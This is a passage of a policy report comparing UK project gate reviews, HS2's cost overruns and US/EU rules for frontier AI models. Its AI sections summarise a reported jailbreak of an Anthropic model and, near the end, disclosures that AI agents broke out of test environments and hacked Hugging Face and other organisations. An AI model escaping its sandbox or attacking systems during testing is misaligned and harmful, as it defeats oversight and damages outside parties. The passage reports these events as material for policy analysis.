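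| Amber | 63% | 58% (109 projects) |
| Red | 15% | 18% (34 projects) |

In 2026, 17 of the 189 projects were exempt from publishing a rating. The projects rated red were larger than average. They accounted for £244 billion, or about 26 per cent, of the portfolio's whole-life cost of £924.2 billion, according to Highways Magazine. Of the 68 infrastructure and construction projects, 10 were rated red and 39 amber, according to BCIS, which supplies data on building costs.

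Neither the rise in red ratings nor the rise in green ones shows whether the reviews are working, because the ratings are forecasts. A project may still overrun after a green rating or recover after a red one.

Many of the ratings in the annual report come from the projects' owners. NISTA supplies the rating only if it has reviewed or actively supported the project in the past six months. Owners may be too hopeful, for the same reasons that promoters underestimate costs. If NISTA reviewed more projects and found problems that their owners had missed, the number of red ratings would rise because the reviews were working.

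The projects also change from year to year. During 2025–26, 42 projects left the portfolio and 18 joined. Of those that left, 17 were green, 21 amber and only 3 red. If nothing else had changed, these departures alone would have raised the red share from 15 to about 16 per cent:

(31 − 3) / (213 − 42) ≈ 16%

The government attributes the higher share of red projects to such changes in the portfolio, not to a significant decline in performance. This explains only part of the increase, because the number of red projects also rose, from 31 to 34, which departures can't cause. Either some of the 18 new projects were red or some older ones got worse. New projects often have low ratings because their plans are still uncertain, so the increase may not be alarming.

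Comparisons over longer periods are harder still, because the rating scale has changed. In early 2012 it had five colours, including one between amber and red, and nobody can tell how reviewers today would rate the projects given that colour. The 19 per cent of projects (39 of 205) that had one of the two worst ratings then cannot be compared directly with the 18 per cent that were red in 2026.

Of the 42 projects that left in 2025–26, 26 reported that they had delivered their objectives and 7 closed early. These numbers are closer to real outcomes, but they do not show whether the 26 cost what the government expected when it approved them. It is also unclear whether the seven closed because reviewers prompted a sensible decision or because the projects had failed.

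NISTA has recently started using an AI tool, the Early Warning System, to identify projects at risk of being rated red. It says the tool has already been useful for projects that NISTA isn't actively monitoring. The tool predicts ratings, so somebody would have to compare its warnings with final costs to find out whether it also predicts overruns.

### Correcting estimates for optimism

British planners also try to correct optimism directly, by adding a percentage to early cost estimates. This addition is called an optimism-bias uplift. In its simplest form, if similar projects have cost 30 per cent more than their early estimates, the planner adds 30 per cent to the new one. Reference class forecasting is a more careful version of the same idea, and NISTA's Gate 1 guide tells reviewers to ask whether an infrastructure project has used it. They should also check that the past projects are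 numerous and similar enough, and ask for an explanation if the new estimate differs from them. (In one place, the guide spells out the abbreviation RCF as "Revolving Credit Facility", a kind of bank loan.)

An uplift to a project's cost estimate reduces the overrun without making the project cheaper. The benefit would come from better choices about which projects to approve. Suppose a prison has an early estimate of 100, will cost 130 and is worth 120 to the country. Correcting the estimate to 130 gives ministers a reason to reject the prison that they would not have at 100. A study that measured only overruns would miss this benefit.

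People may also change their behaviour once they know about the uplift. A planner who expects the Treasury to add 30 per cent might reduce the original estimate from 100 to 80. The corrected figure would be 104, and a prison that cost 130 would still overrun by 25 per cent. Or a project manager might treat the uplift as money to spend, as Norwegian agencies may be tempted to do with the reserve between their target and the approved budget. The estimates would then look accurate, but the uplift would have made the prisons more expensive.

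A convincing evaluation would therefore need the original estimate, the corrected estimate and the final cost of many projects, from before and after planners began using uplifts. It would also need to include projects that ministers rejected because the corrected estimate was higher. Neither of the two National Audit Office audits tested any of this, and the delivery confidence ratings can't be used to test it because they contain no costs.

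### Why the evidence is weaker than Norway's

The British evidence is much weaker than Norway's. Norwegian researchers have at least compared final costs with approved budgets, and roads that went through review with earlier roads. The National Audit Office's audits make no such comparison and rely on interviews, surveys, documents and a handful of cases. They show that British reviews were cheap, that officials valued them and that they sometimes influenced a decision, but they can't show whether the reviews reduced cost overruns.

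One reason is that a Norwegian QA2 ends with cost figures, whereas a British review ends with a colour rating and a list of recommendations, whose effect is much harder to check. Suppose reviewers tell the Ministry of Justice to hire a more experienced commercial director, the ministry does so, and the prisons open on budget. The advice may have prevented an overrun, or the prisons may have been going to open on budget anyway.

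The baseline for measuring overruns is also less clear in Britain than in Norway. Norway's Parliament approves one budget for each project, which is an obvious baseline, though the estimate may already have grown by then. A British project has a different estimate in each of its three business cases, and a reset can replace them all. In 2010 the auditors found that project teams in the central portfolio treated costs inconsistently. In early 2012, the teams on 25 projects admitted that they had not reported their full costs.

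Most importantly, the British government lacked information it needed: in 2012 its central data on major projects did not record outcomes, or even definite start and end dates. By then, Norway's finance ministry had been funding the Concept programme for a decade. The British government still stops tracking many projects too early, because projects can leave the portfolio before they are finished. NISTA says that leaving rarely marks the end of delivery.

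Better evidence about gate reviews may come from project evaluations. All major projects must now be evaluated, according to the UK government's *Progress report on the Government Major Projects Evaluation Review Action Plan* (2026), and the Treasury requires projects that need its approval to log their evaluation plans and results in a central register. These evaluations could show which projects delivered what they promised. To learn anything about the reviews, researchers would also need to know what the reviewers said at each gate, what the project changed as a result, and how similar projects fared without a review. The last may become easier to find out, because many large projects have been outside NISTA's reviews since April 2026. But the government left them out because it considers them less in need of central help, so a simple comparison would make NISTA's reviews look worse than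 they are.

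## High Speed 2 and the warnings its reviewers gave

High Speed 2, or HS2, is a railway under construction between London and Birmingham. The original plan extended it to Manchester and Leeds. In 2012 the published estimate for Phase 1, the London to Birmingham section, was £20.5 billion. By 2026 it had reached £82.2 billion, four times as much, according to Lovegrove's *Review of implications for the Civil Service and wider public sector* (2026), which the prime minister commissioned from a former senior official. Both figures are in 2019 prices and include the full allowance for risk.

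Reviewers examined HS2 throughout this time, and several of them gave warnings. The record is detailed enough to show what became of those warnings.

### Speed, tunnels and an early bill

HS2's planners made some of its most expensive choices before much design work had been done. Stewart (2025), in *Major Transport Projects Governance and Assurance Review*, describes how a plan to add capacity became a plan for the best and fastest high-speed railway in the world. The new aim ruled out reusing the proven design of Britain's first high-speed line, High Speed 1. The government took a bill for Phase 1 to Parliament in 2013, when the design was about 4 per cent complete.

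The High Speed 2 bill was a hybrid bill, which lets people directly affected by a project petition for changes. According to the BBC, many MPs along the route told the prime minister, David Cameron, that they would support the line only with major compromises. The length of tunnel grew from 20 kilometres to 48.

Morten Welde and Vedran Zerjav call HS2 "a cautionary tale in front-end planning and governance" in the title of a 2026 paper, which NTNU's Concept programme lists among its publications. The description fits these early choices, because once the bill had fixed the route, later reviewers could question the price of a station or viaduct but had little chance of getting a cheaper kind of railway.

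### Reviews from 2011 to 2026

An early Major Projects Authority *Project Assessment Review (PAR)*, probably from June 2011, rated HS2 Amber and warned that the rating would fall to Amber/Red unless the project dealt with critical problems within three months. The Authority's *MPA Project Assessment Review (PAR) Report* (2011), based on three or four days of evidence that autumn, lowered the rating to Amber/Red, the second-worst of five. Two reviews in 2012 gave the same rating, according to the campaign group Stop HS2's *Information Commissioner demands release of secret HS2 report* (2013).

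In June 2013, the Information Commissioner, who rules on disputes over official secrecy, ordered the government to release the autumn 2011 report. The government vetoed the order. It began publishing the early reports only in 2015, after the Supreme Court had restricted such vetoes, so MPs started work on the bill without the reports.

In 2016 the chancellor asked the head of the civil service, Jeremy Heywood, to find savings. His first report, the Cabinet Office's *HS2*, estimated that Phase 1 would likely cost £1 billion more than its budget and found savings that would roughly close the gap. It called HS2 Ltd, the state-owned company building the line, "professional and well-led". His second report, the Cabinet Office's *HS2 Periodic Update*, raised the possible savings to about £8 billion across the whole project. The government released both reports ten years later, in the Cabinet Office's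 *Cabinet Secretary 2016 HS2* (2026).

| Date | Reviewer | Phase 1 estimate at the time | Judgement | Public at the time? | What ministers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | Major Projects Authority | £20.5bn (2019 prices) | Amber/Red | No | Took a bill to Parliament in 2013 |
| June 2015 | Major Projects Authority, annual report | £26.8bn (2019 prices) | Amber/Red | Yes | Continued with the bill |
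| May 2016 | Jeremy Heywood | £25.7bn (P50, no price base given) | Slightly over budget, but savings available | No | Continued; the bill became law in 2017 |
| January 2020 | National Audit Office | £35–45bn (2019 prices) | Estimates should be ranges, not single figures | Yes | Used ranges from 2020 |
| January 2020 | Lord Berkeley, vice chair of the Oakervee panel | £35–45bn (2019 prices) | Costs and schedule not credible | Yes | Went ahead |
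| February 2020 | Panel led by Douglas Oakervee | £35–45bn (2019 prices) | Build the whole route, with conditions | Yes | Went ahead, but did not meet all the conditions |
| July 2024 | National Audit Office | £54–66bn (HS2 Ltd, 2019 prices) | Budget of £44.6bn unachievable | Yes | Commissioned James Stewart's review |
| June 2025 | James Stewart | No agreed estimate | Project needs a fundamental reset | Yes, with redactions | Accepted all his recommendations |
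| May 2026 | Stephen Lovegrove | £70.9–82.2bn (2019 prices) | Officials had failed to convey the risk | Yes | Decided to finish Phase 1 with slower trains |
| June 2026 | National Audit Office | £70.9–82.2bn (2019 prices) | Reset sensible, but estimates still very uncertain | Yes | Due to set a firm budget and schedule by spring 2027 |

### The decision to build

By 2019 officials knew that the old budget was too low. The transport department formally assessed four times that year whether it could properly keep spending on HS2. Each time it concluded that it could, because the government was about to decide the project's future. But each time it also stated that Phase 1 was not feasible with the money available, and officials considered Phase 1 low value for money unless the government built the northern sections too.

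Boris Johnson's government asked Douglas Oakervee to review the options. He had previously chaired HS2 Ltd, so he was not really an outsider. Almost all of his panel recommended building the full route. According to Prospect, a British magazine, few people read past that recommendation to its conditions. Oakervee thought the line was worth building only as a whole. He wanted the government to reconsider the very high speeds, renegotiate the construction contracts or invite new bids, and improve control of the project.

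Lord Berkeley, the panel's vice chair, published a dissenting report that questioned the costs, the schedule and HS2 Ltd's ability to manage the work. Lovegrove finds that Berkeley's estimates were much closer to current estimates than the ones ministers relied on. He adds that there was good reason to doubt Berkeley's method, and that some later increases had causes Berkeley had not identified. When many critics offer different figures, one will end up closest partly by luck.

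On 21 January 2020 officials advised ministers that they "cannot be confident that the costs of HS2 will not rise further". But they also reassured them that the budget could absorb the cost increases seen in 70 to 75 per cent of comparable projects. Lovegrove argues that nobody could make that comparison reliably with the information available. The officials also left out the option of delaying construction to find a better design or contracts. Johnson, the chancellor and the transport secretary decided to go ahead about two weeks later.

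The reassuring figure came from reference class forecasting. The transport department started with an estimate of £35 billion, set a target of £40 billion (P50) and capped the total at £45 billion (P75). Stewart thinks these percentiles were too optimistic and would generally prefer P70 for the target and P95 for the total. But a P95 from the same forecast would probably still have been far too low. If the possible costs followed a bell curve, P95 would be about 2.4 times as far above P50 as P75 is:

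£40 billion + 2.4 × £5 billion = £52 billion

Real overruns include more extreme cases than a bell curve allows, so the true P95 would have been somewhat higher, but £52 billion is still well below the £70.9 billion at the bottom of the current range. The starting estimate was probably a bigger problem than the percentile. Stewart reports that the prices in the main construction contracts had been driven down to what people thought was affordable, and adding a percentage to an unrealistic estimate doesn't make it realistic.

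### The cancellation and the reset

The government cut back the branch to Leeds in November 2021. In October 2023 Rishi Sunak's government made the most drastic decision in HS2's history, cancelling everything north of Birmingham. According to The Political Quarterly, it did so without consulting the National Infrastructure Commission or the Infrastructure and Projects Authority, which ran the gate reviews. The cancellation left only Phase 1, which government officials had considered low value on its own in 2019. Parliament's spending watchdog found that what remained was very poor value for money, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Delivering HS2 and Euston* (2026).

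The government accepted all the recommendations in Stewart's review, according to the Department for Transport's *Transport Secretary draws line under HS2 mismanagement with bold reset plan* (2025). A month later the department admitted it could not say with confidence what HS2 would cost or when it would open.

In May 2026 the transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, told Parliament in *HS2 reset* that Phase 1 would now cost between £87.7 billion and £102.7 billion. This range combines past spending at the prices actually paid with future work at 2025 prices. Trains should start running from Birmingham to Old Oak Common, in west London, between May 2036 and October 2039. The full line to Euston, in central London, should open between May 2040 and December 2043. The first trains were originally due by the end of 2026, according to Civil Service World's *HS2 reset*.

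The National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026) says that costs have doubled since 2020. The bottom of the cost range did double, rising by 103 per cent after inflation, from £35 billion to £70.9 billion, but the top rose by 83 per cent.

The department calculates that if it had known the current costs in 2020, it would have expected only 30 to 40 pence of benefits per pound spent. But it calculates that finishing the line now will bring between £1.50 and £6.40 of benefits per pound. Both estimates can be right. Suppose a railway costs 100 in total and brings benefits worth 35, so it should never have been started. Once the government has spent 50, finishing it costs another 50, but abandoning it might cost 30, to fill in tunnels and make the land safe. Finishing then costs only 20 more than abandoning it, and brings benefits worth 35.

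Reviewers at that stage can reasonably recommend finishing a railway that the government should not have started. Alexander told Parliament that cancelling HS2 could cost almost as much as completing it. The government now wants to extend the line again. Vickers (2026) reports in *Inside The Government's Plan To Restore HS2's Birmingham-Manchester Link* on how the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, might restore the route to Manchester.

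### Did the reviewers miss it?

Most official reviewers saw that HS2 was risky but badly underestimated how much it would cost. Heywood had access to the company, the department and international comparisons, and still thought Phase 1 was only about £1 billion over budget. Oakervee's panel questioned Berkeley at length and dismissed his conclusions as unfounded. The consultants who checked the figures for the transport department missed the problem too.

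One reason is that the reviewers depended on the same source, HS2 Ltd, which supplied most of the information that its board, the department and ministers used. In 2019 one board member described the board's papers as "a veil" that made bad news hard to identify, and a review two years later found little improvement. Stewart counts eight reviews of the main construction contracts by HS2 Ltd's independent assurance panel before the company awarded them, but all eight reviewed the company's figures, so they were not independent estimates. Stewart also found that the company's own checks focused on how staff had produced the figures and did too little to test whether the figures were right.

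HS2 Ltd's analysis of the cost increase also suggests that a better review before construction could have found much of the problem. The analysis compares the 2020 budget of £44.6 billion with the £93.2 billion that the company now aims to spend.

| Cause | Share of the increase |
|---|---|
| Inflation | 34% |
| Underestimated work | 32% |
| Inefficient construction | 23% |
| Necessary work missing from the plan | 11% |

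Work that was underestimated or left out accounts for 43 per cent of the cost increase, or about two-thirds excluding inflation. Reviewers could in principle have found these problems before construction began. The National Audit Office has not audited these shares, and HS2 Ltd's new managers have some incentive to blame their predecessors' estimates rather than current performance.

### Did anyone listen?

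The government ignored some specific, correct warnings for years. In 2020 Oakervee wanted better construction contracts, but the government let HS2 Ltd go ahead without improved prices. Two of the contractor groups did not agree to terms with less risk for taxpayers until July 2026, according to Construction Enquirer's *HS2 renegotiates contracts with construction giants* (2026). Oakervee also wanted ministers to reconsider the trains' speed, and six years later they cut the top speed from 360 to 320 kilometres an hour. HS2 Ltd expects this to save £1 billion to £2.5 billion, although slower journeys will reduce the benefits by about £1.3 billion.

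Stewart found that reviewers sometimes made their warnings easy to overlook. Most of the assurance panel's reports used one of the two middle ratings, "reasonable" or "moderate", and gave serious reservations only in the text. In some reports, the panel said directors should resolve particular problems before approving the work, but Stewart could not establish whether anyone had given this advice enough weight. After HS2 Ltd awarded the contracts, the panel reviewed them only once more, so it had little opportunity to check.

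Stewart knew of at least four other reviews under way at the same time as his, and thought that important messages were getting lost among them. By February 2026 the department and HS2 Ltd had carried out 45 of the 124 recommendations they had accepted from four outside reviews. Most of the rest are due by spring 2027.

Secrecy can explain only part of this. Ministers could read the early, unpublished reports, and Berkeley published his dissent before they decided.

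### Did ministers go ahead anyway?

Ministers had reasons to continue that had little to do with the estimates. HS2 was meant to bring investment to the Midlands and the north, and both Stewart and Lovegrove describe political pressure to keep it moving. People working on the project feared that a delay would lead to cancellation. The extra tunnels were also a deliberate choice, since they won support for the bill.

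Ministers did not know they were approving an £80 billion railway. Officials had told them that costs might rise, but that the budget should cover most of the increases seen on similar projects. Ministers might have gone ahead even with an accurate estimate, as Norway's Parliament did with the Stad tunnel, but officials never gave them one.

The missed costs therefore mainly explain the 2020 decision. Ignored warnings better explain why HS2 Ltd signed poor contracts, and politics explains why nobody stopped to improve them. A more accurate review would have needed a cost estimate that didn't rely on HS2 Ltd's, and it would have had to reach ministers before they committed themselves.

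### What one railway cannot show

HS2 is famous because it went wrong. Projects that reviewers improved, or persuaded a department to drop, get far less attention, so HS2 is weak evidence of how often reviews fail. HS2 is also much larger than most projects, and nobody can tell whether it would have cost even more without its reviews.

HS2's outcome does not prove that its Amber/Red ratings were a useful warning. The 2015 annual report counted 112 major projects in danger of failing and 76 likely to succeed, according to Rail Technology Magazine's *HS2 delivery ‘in doubt’* (2015). If the government had stopped all 112, it would have abandoned most of its programme. To find out how useful the ratings were, researchers would have to follow all 188 projects and compare how the two groups turned out.

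## Reviews and audits of AI models required in the United States and the European Union

No main law on frontier AI in the United States or the European Union requires a developer to wait for an outside review before deploying a model. Norway does not let a ministry ask Parliament to fund a large computer system until outsiders have reviewed its figures. AI developers have a growing number of duties to test their models, publish their safety policies and, in one American state, submit to yearly audits, but these duties mostly leave the decision to release a model with the company.

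The American government has gone further than these laws suggest. In June 2026 its orders led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to withdraw two models three days after releasing them. Two weeks later OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, limited the release of a new model at the government's request. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system, in which developers need permission in practice even though no law requires it.

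### The executive order of 2 June

Federal policy changed because of a model that was unusually good at hacking. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and the administration began working on a response. It briefly considered licensing the most powerful models, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from a Washington think tank, but settled on something much lighter. President Trump signed the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It told federal agencies to set up the following process within 60 days:

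1. The agencies develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered.
3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model.
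4. The developer and the government choose these partners together. They might include banks or companies that run power grids.

Suppose a developer wants banks to have a covered model on 1 March and the public to have it on 1 April. Government testers could start at the end of January, but 30 days is a maximum, so the developer could give them only two days. The order does not require the testers to write a report, or the developer to wait for one. It also states that it does not authorise any compulsory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. The order therefore does not make release depend on a review. By contrast, even the early British gate reviews were compulsory on paper, though departments could skip them in practice.

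In *Noteworthy* (2026), researchers at CNAS, another Washington think tank, go through the order line by line. Michelle Nie notes that an earlier draft gave the government 90 days, which some people in the industry thought too long. James Sanders points out that the order covers only cyber risks, not others such as help with biological weapons. It also covers only models that a company plans to release to others, so a developer could use a powerful model in its own research for months without offering the government access. Sanders thinks the order could encourage companies to keep more models in-house.

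The classified tests are also unusual. Evaluators often keep their questions secret so that developers can't train models on the answers, but they routinely publish their methods and results. If the NSA keeps its methods and results secret too, outsiders have to trust that it sets the threshold sensibly. The order also doesn't settle what happens if a developer and the government disagree about whether a model is covered.

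The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, adds that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or the review is too short to find the risks. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed what it could do to a company that refused its requests.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

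On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave access only to a small group of organisations that used it to defend computer systems.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get an export licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to *License to model* (2026), an account by the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

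The government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. An official told Axios that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success (*Scoop*, 2026). David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, said the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and the company refused. Another official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

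Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), writing that the letter had given no details and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

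Two and a half weeks later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the same demonstration.

If this is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not stop attackers from getting what this jailbreak offered, because they could have got it from a weaker model. But the test covers only what the Amazon researchers asked for, not what a skilled attacker could have got out of Fable 5 with more time, which may be what worried officials. The government did not explain its reasoning in its letter, so outsiders can mostly check only one side of the argument.

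Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. That makes it hard to see why the original safeguards justified an emergency withdrawal, though CAISI's researchers may have meant strong compared with other companies' safeguards.

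The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, fast warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests.

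The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable 5's release, whereas British ministers took six years to act on Oakervee's doubts about HS2's top speed. But the department acted on one report, without giving the company a written explanation or an agreed test for getting the models back.

### A law written for exports

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains how export law could apply to an AI model. American export rules cover information as well as goods, and showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. In June 2026 it used export controls to limit access to an AI model for the first time.

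It is less clear that the rules apply to a model that people use over the internet. When a customer in Paris asks Fable 5 a question, the customer receives an answer, but the model stays on servers that Anthropic controls. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to this kind of remote use, which suggests that many members doubted the existing law covered it. The government could argue that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. But according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the letter named the two models rather than any dangerous answers, and answers that do not exist yet may not count as exports under the department's own interpretation of its rules.

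Rozenshtein considers the legal basis at least plausible, but the law fit the problem poorly. If Fable 5's safeguards were dangerously weak, an American criminal could exploit them as easily as a foreign one, yet the letter applied only to foreigners. It stopped Americans from using the model only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from foreign users.

### GPT-5.6 and a framework nobody can read

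On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6. It had planned to release the model to everyone, but the government asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" when he announced it. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company to release the model broadly.

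*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner for the Center for American Progress, argues that these events together work like a licensing system. No single step amounts to a licence, but OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's model off the market, so it could hardly treat a request as optional. The think tank is left-leaning and hostile to the administration, but the inference is reasonable. It is not certain, since OpenAI might have accepted a 12-day delay anyway to stay on good terms with officials.

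The administration reportedly finalised the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. By October, Conner was still asking which models it covered, who had been able to read it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In November 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

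Anyone can read the rules for Norway's project reviews, even though the country's ministers also keep their memos to the Cabinet secret. The equivalent rules in the United States aren't public, so a small AI company there can't look up whether its next model will need 30 days of testing, and a member of Congress can't easily check whether the government treats Anthropic and OpenAI alike.

The lack of a published standard matters because the government had other disputes with Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the export controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose them on other models with comparable hacking abilities. This doesn't prove that officials were retaliating against Anthropic, but a published standard would have made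 retaliation much easier to rule out.

### The three state laws

States began regulating frontier developers before the federal government did, and against its wishes. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that allows the attorney general to sue states over AI laws he considers unconstitutional, according to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2025).

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone carry out an attack that kills more than 50 people. The framework must also describe how they decide whether their safeguards are good enough and how they use outsiders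 to check.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, including how much outside testers were involved. A developer that used no outside testers could comply by saying so. Large developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, which the federal order does not cover.

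The developer largely sets its own standard. California can fine it up to $1 million for breaking its framework or making false statements about catastrophic risk, but not simply for choosing a high tolerance for danger. A road agency under similar rules would decide for itself how large an overrun was acceptable, publish the figure and pay a fine if it broke its word. This is still useful, because a company that has published a promise is easier to hold to it. But a fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue:

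$1 million / $500 million = 0.2%

**New York's** RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also covers developers with revenue above $500 million. It will require them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by the trade publication The Paypers. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. The ban would have come closer than anything else in American law to a safety requirement for release, though the company would still have been the first to judge the risk.

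Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rest of the law resembles California's and takes effect at the start of 2027.

These audits will take place on a fixed schedule, whereas Norway's QA2 comes just before Parliament commits the money. If an auditor visits every January and a company releases a model in February, the model will have been in use for 11 months by the next audit, and the company may already have replaced it. The audit could show that the company skipped its own tests, which might make it more careful next time, but it would come too late to stop that model's release. How much the audits achieve will also depend on who picks and pays the auditors.

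### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers whose models pose what it calls systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These developers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce any large-scale risks they find. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and help with chemical or biological weapons among the risks. This range is much wider than the one the American order covers.

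Developers can release a model without the Commission's approval, but the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if these are insufficient, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. The Commission can then require the developer to add safeguards, restrict access to the model, or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

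The AI Act therefore gives the Commission an explicit power to withdraw a model, something the Commerce Department did with an export letter. The Act lists the grounds for using this power and the steps that come first, which should make the Commission's decisions more predictable but also slower. Nobody yet knows how well the power works, because the Commission has not publicly used it.

A voluntary code of practice provides the details. Most leading Western developers signed it, but Meta did not, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to write a report before releasing each new high-risk model in Europe, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable, and to share the report with the AI Office. They also agree to have independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is no riskier than one already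 shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

Of these schemes, this comes closest to a front-end review. As in a QA1, someone sets out a case before the release and outsiders test at least part of it. But the developer chooses the outsiders and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the AI Office receives the report but does not have to approve it.

### The rules side by side

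| Rules | Covers | Subject | Timing | Reviewer | Can the authorities stop a release? | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework | Models the NSA director designates | Hacking abilities | Up to 30 days before partners get the model | Federal agencies | No | The order, but not the framework |
| US export controls of June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A reported jailbreak | After release | Commerce Department | Yes, by requiring a licence for foreign access | Statements by both sides |
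| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500m | Catastrophic risks | Before or at release, and during internal use | The developer; outside testers optional | No | Safety framework and a report on each new model |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developers with revenue above $500m | Safety framework and incidents | Continuing duties; incidents within 72 hours | The developer | No | Safety framework |
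| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | The developer, in a yearly audit from 2028 | Once a year | Independent auditor | No | Safety framework |
| EU AI Act | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Large-scale risks | Before and after release | The developer; the AI Office or its experts can also test | Yes, but a release needs no prior approval | Summary of training data |
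| EU code of practice | Companies that sign | Large-scale risks, in more detail | Before release, with later updates | The developer, usually with outside testers | No | Summaries of safety documents where needed |

The authorities in Washington and Brussels that can stop a model's release are not required to review the model first. Only Illinois requires an independent review, and that review is not tied to any particular release.

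### Agents that escaped from tests

The first test of Europe's new powers concerns what AI models did before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment meant to isolate them and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

By early September the Commission had asked several unnamed developers about their cybersecurity, safety and copyright practices, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient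 and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the first requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

The Commission may open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still studying the companies' replies and wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations in the EU.

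The Commission may not have jurisdiction, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and the hacks happened during tests. But MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, explains that this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. One could argue that a test became a real-world test once the agent broke into a real company's computers.

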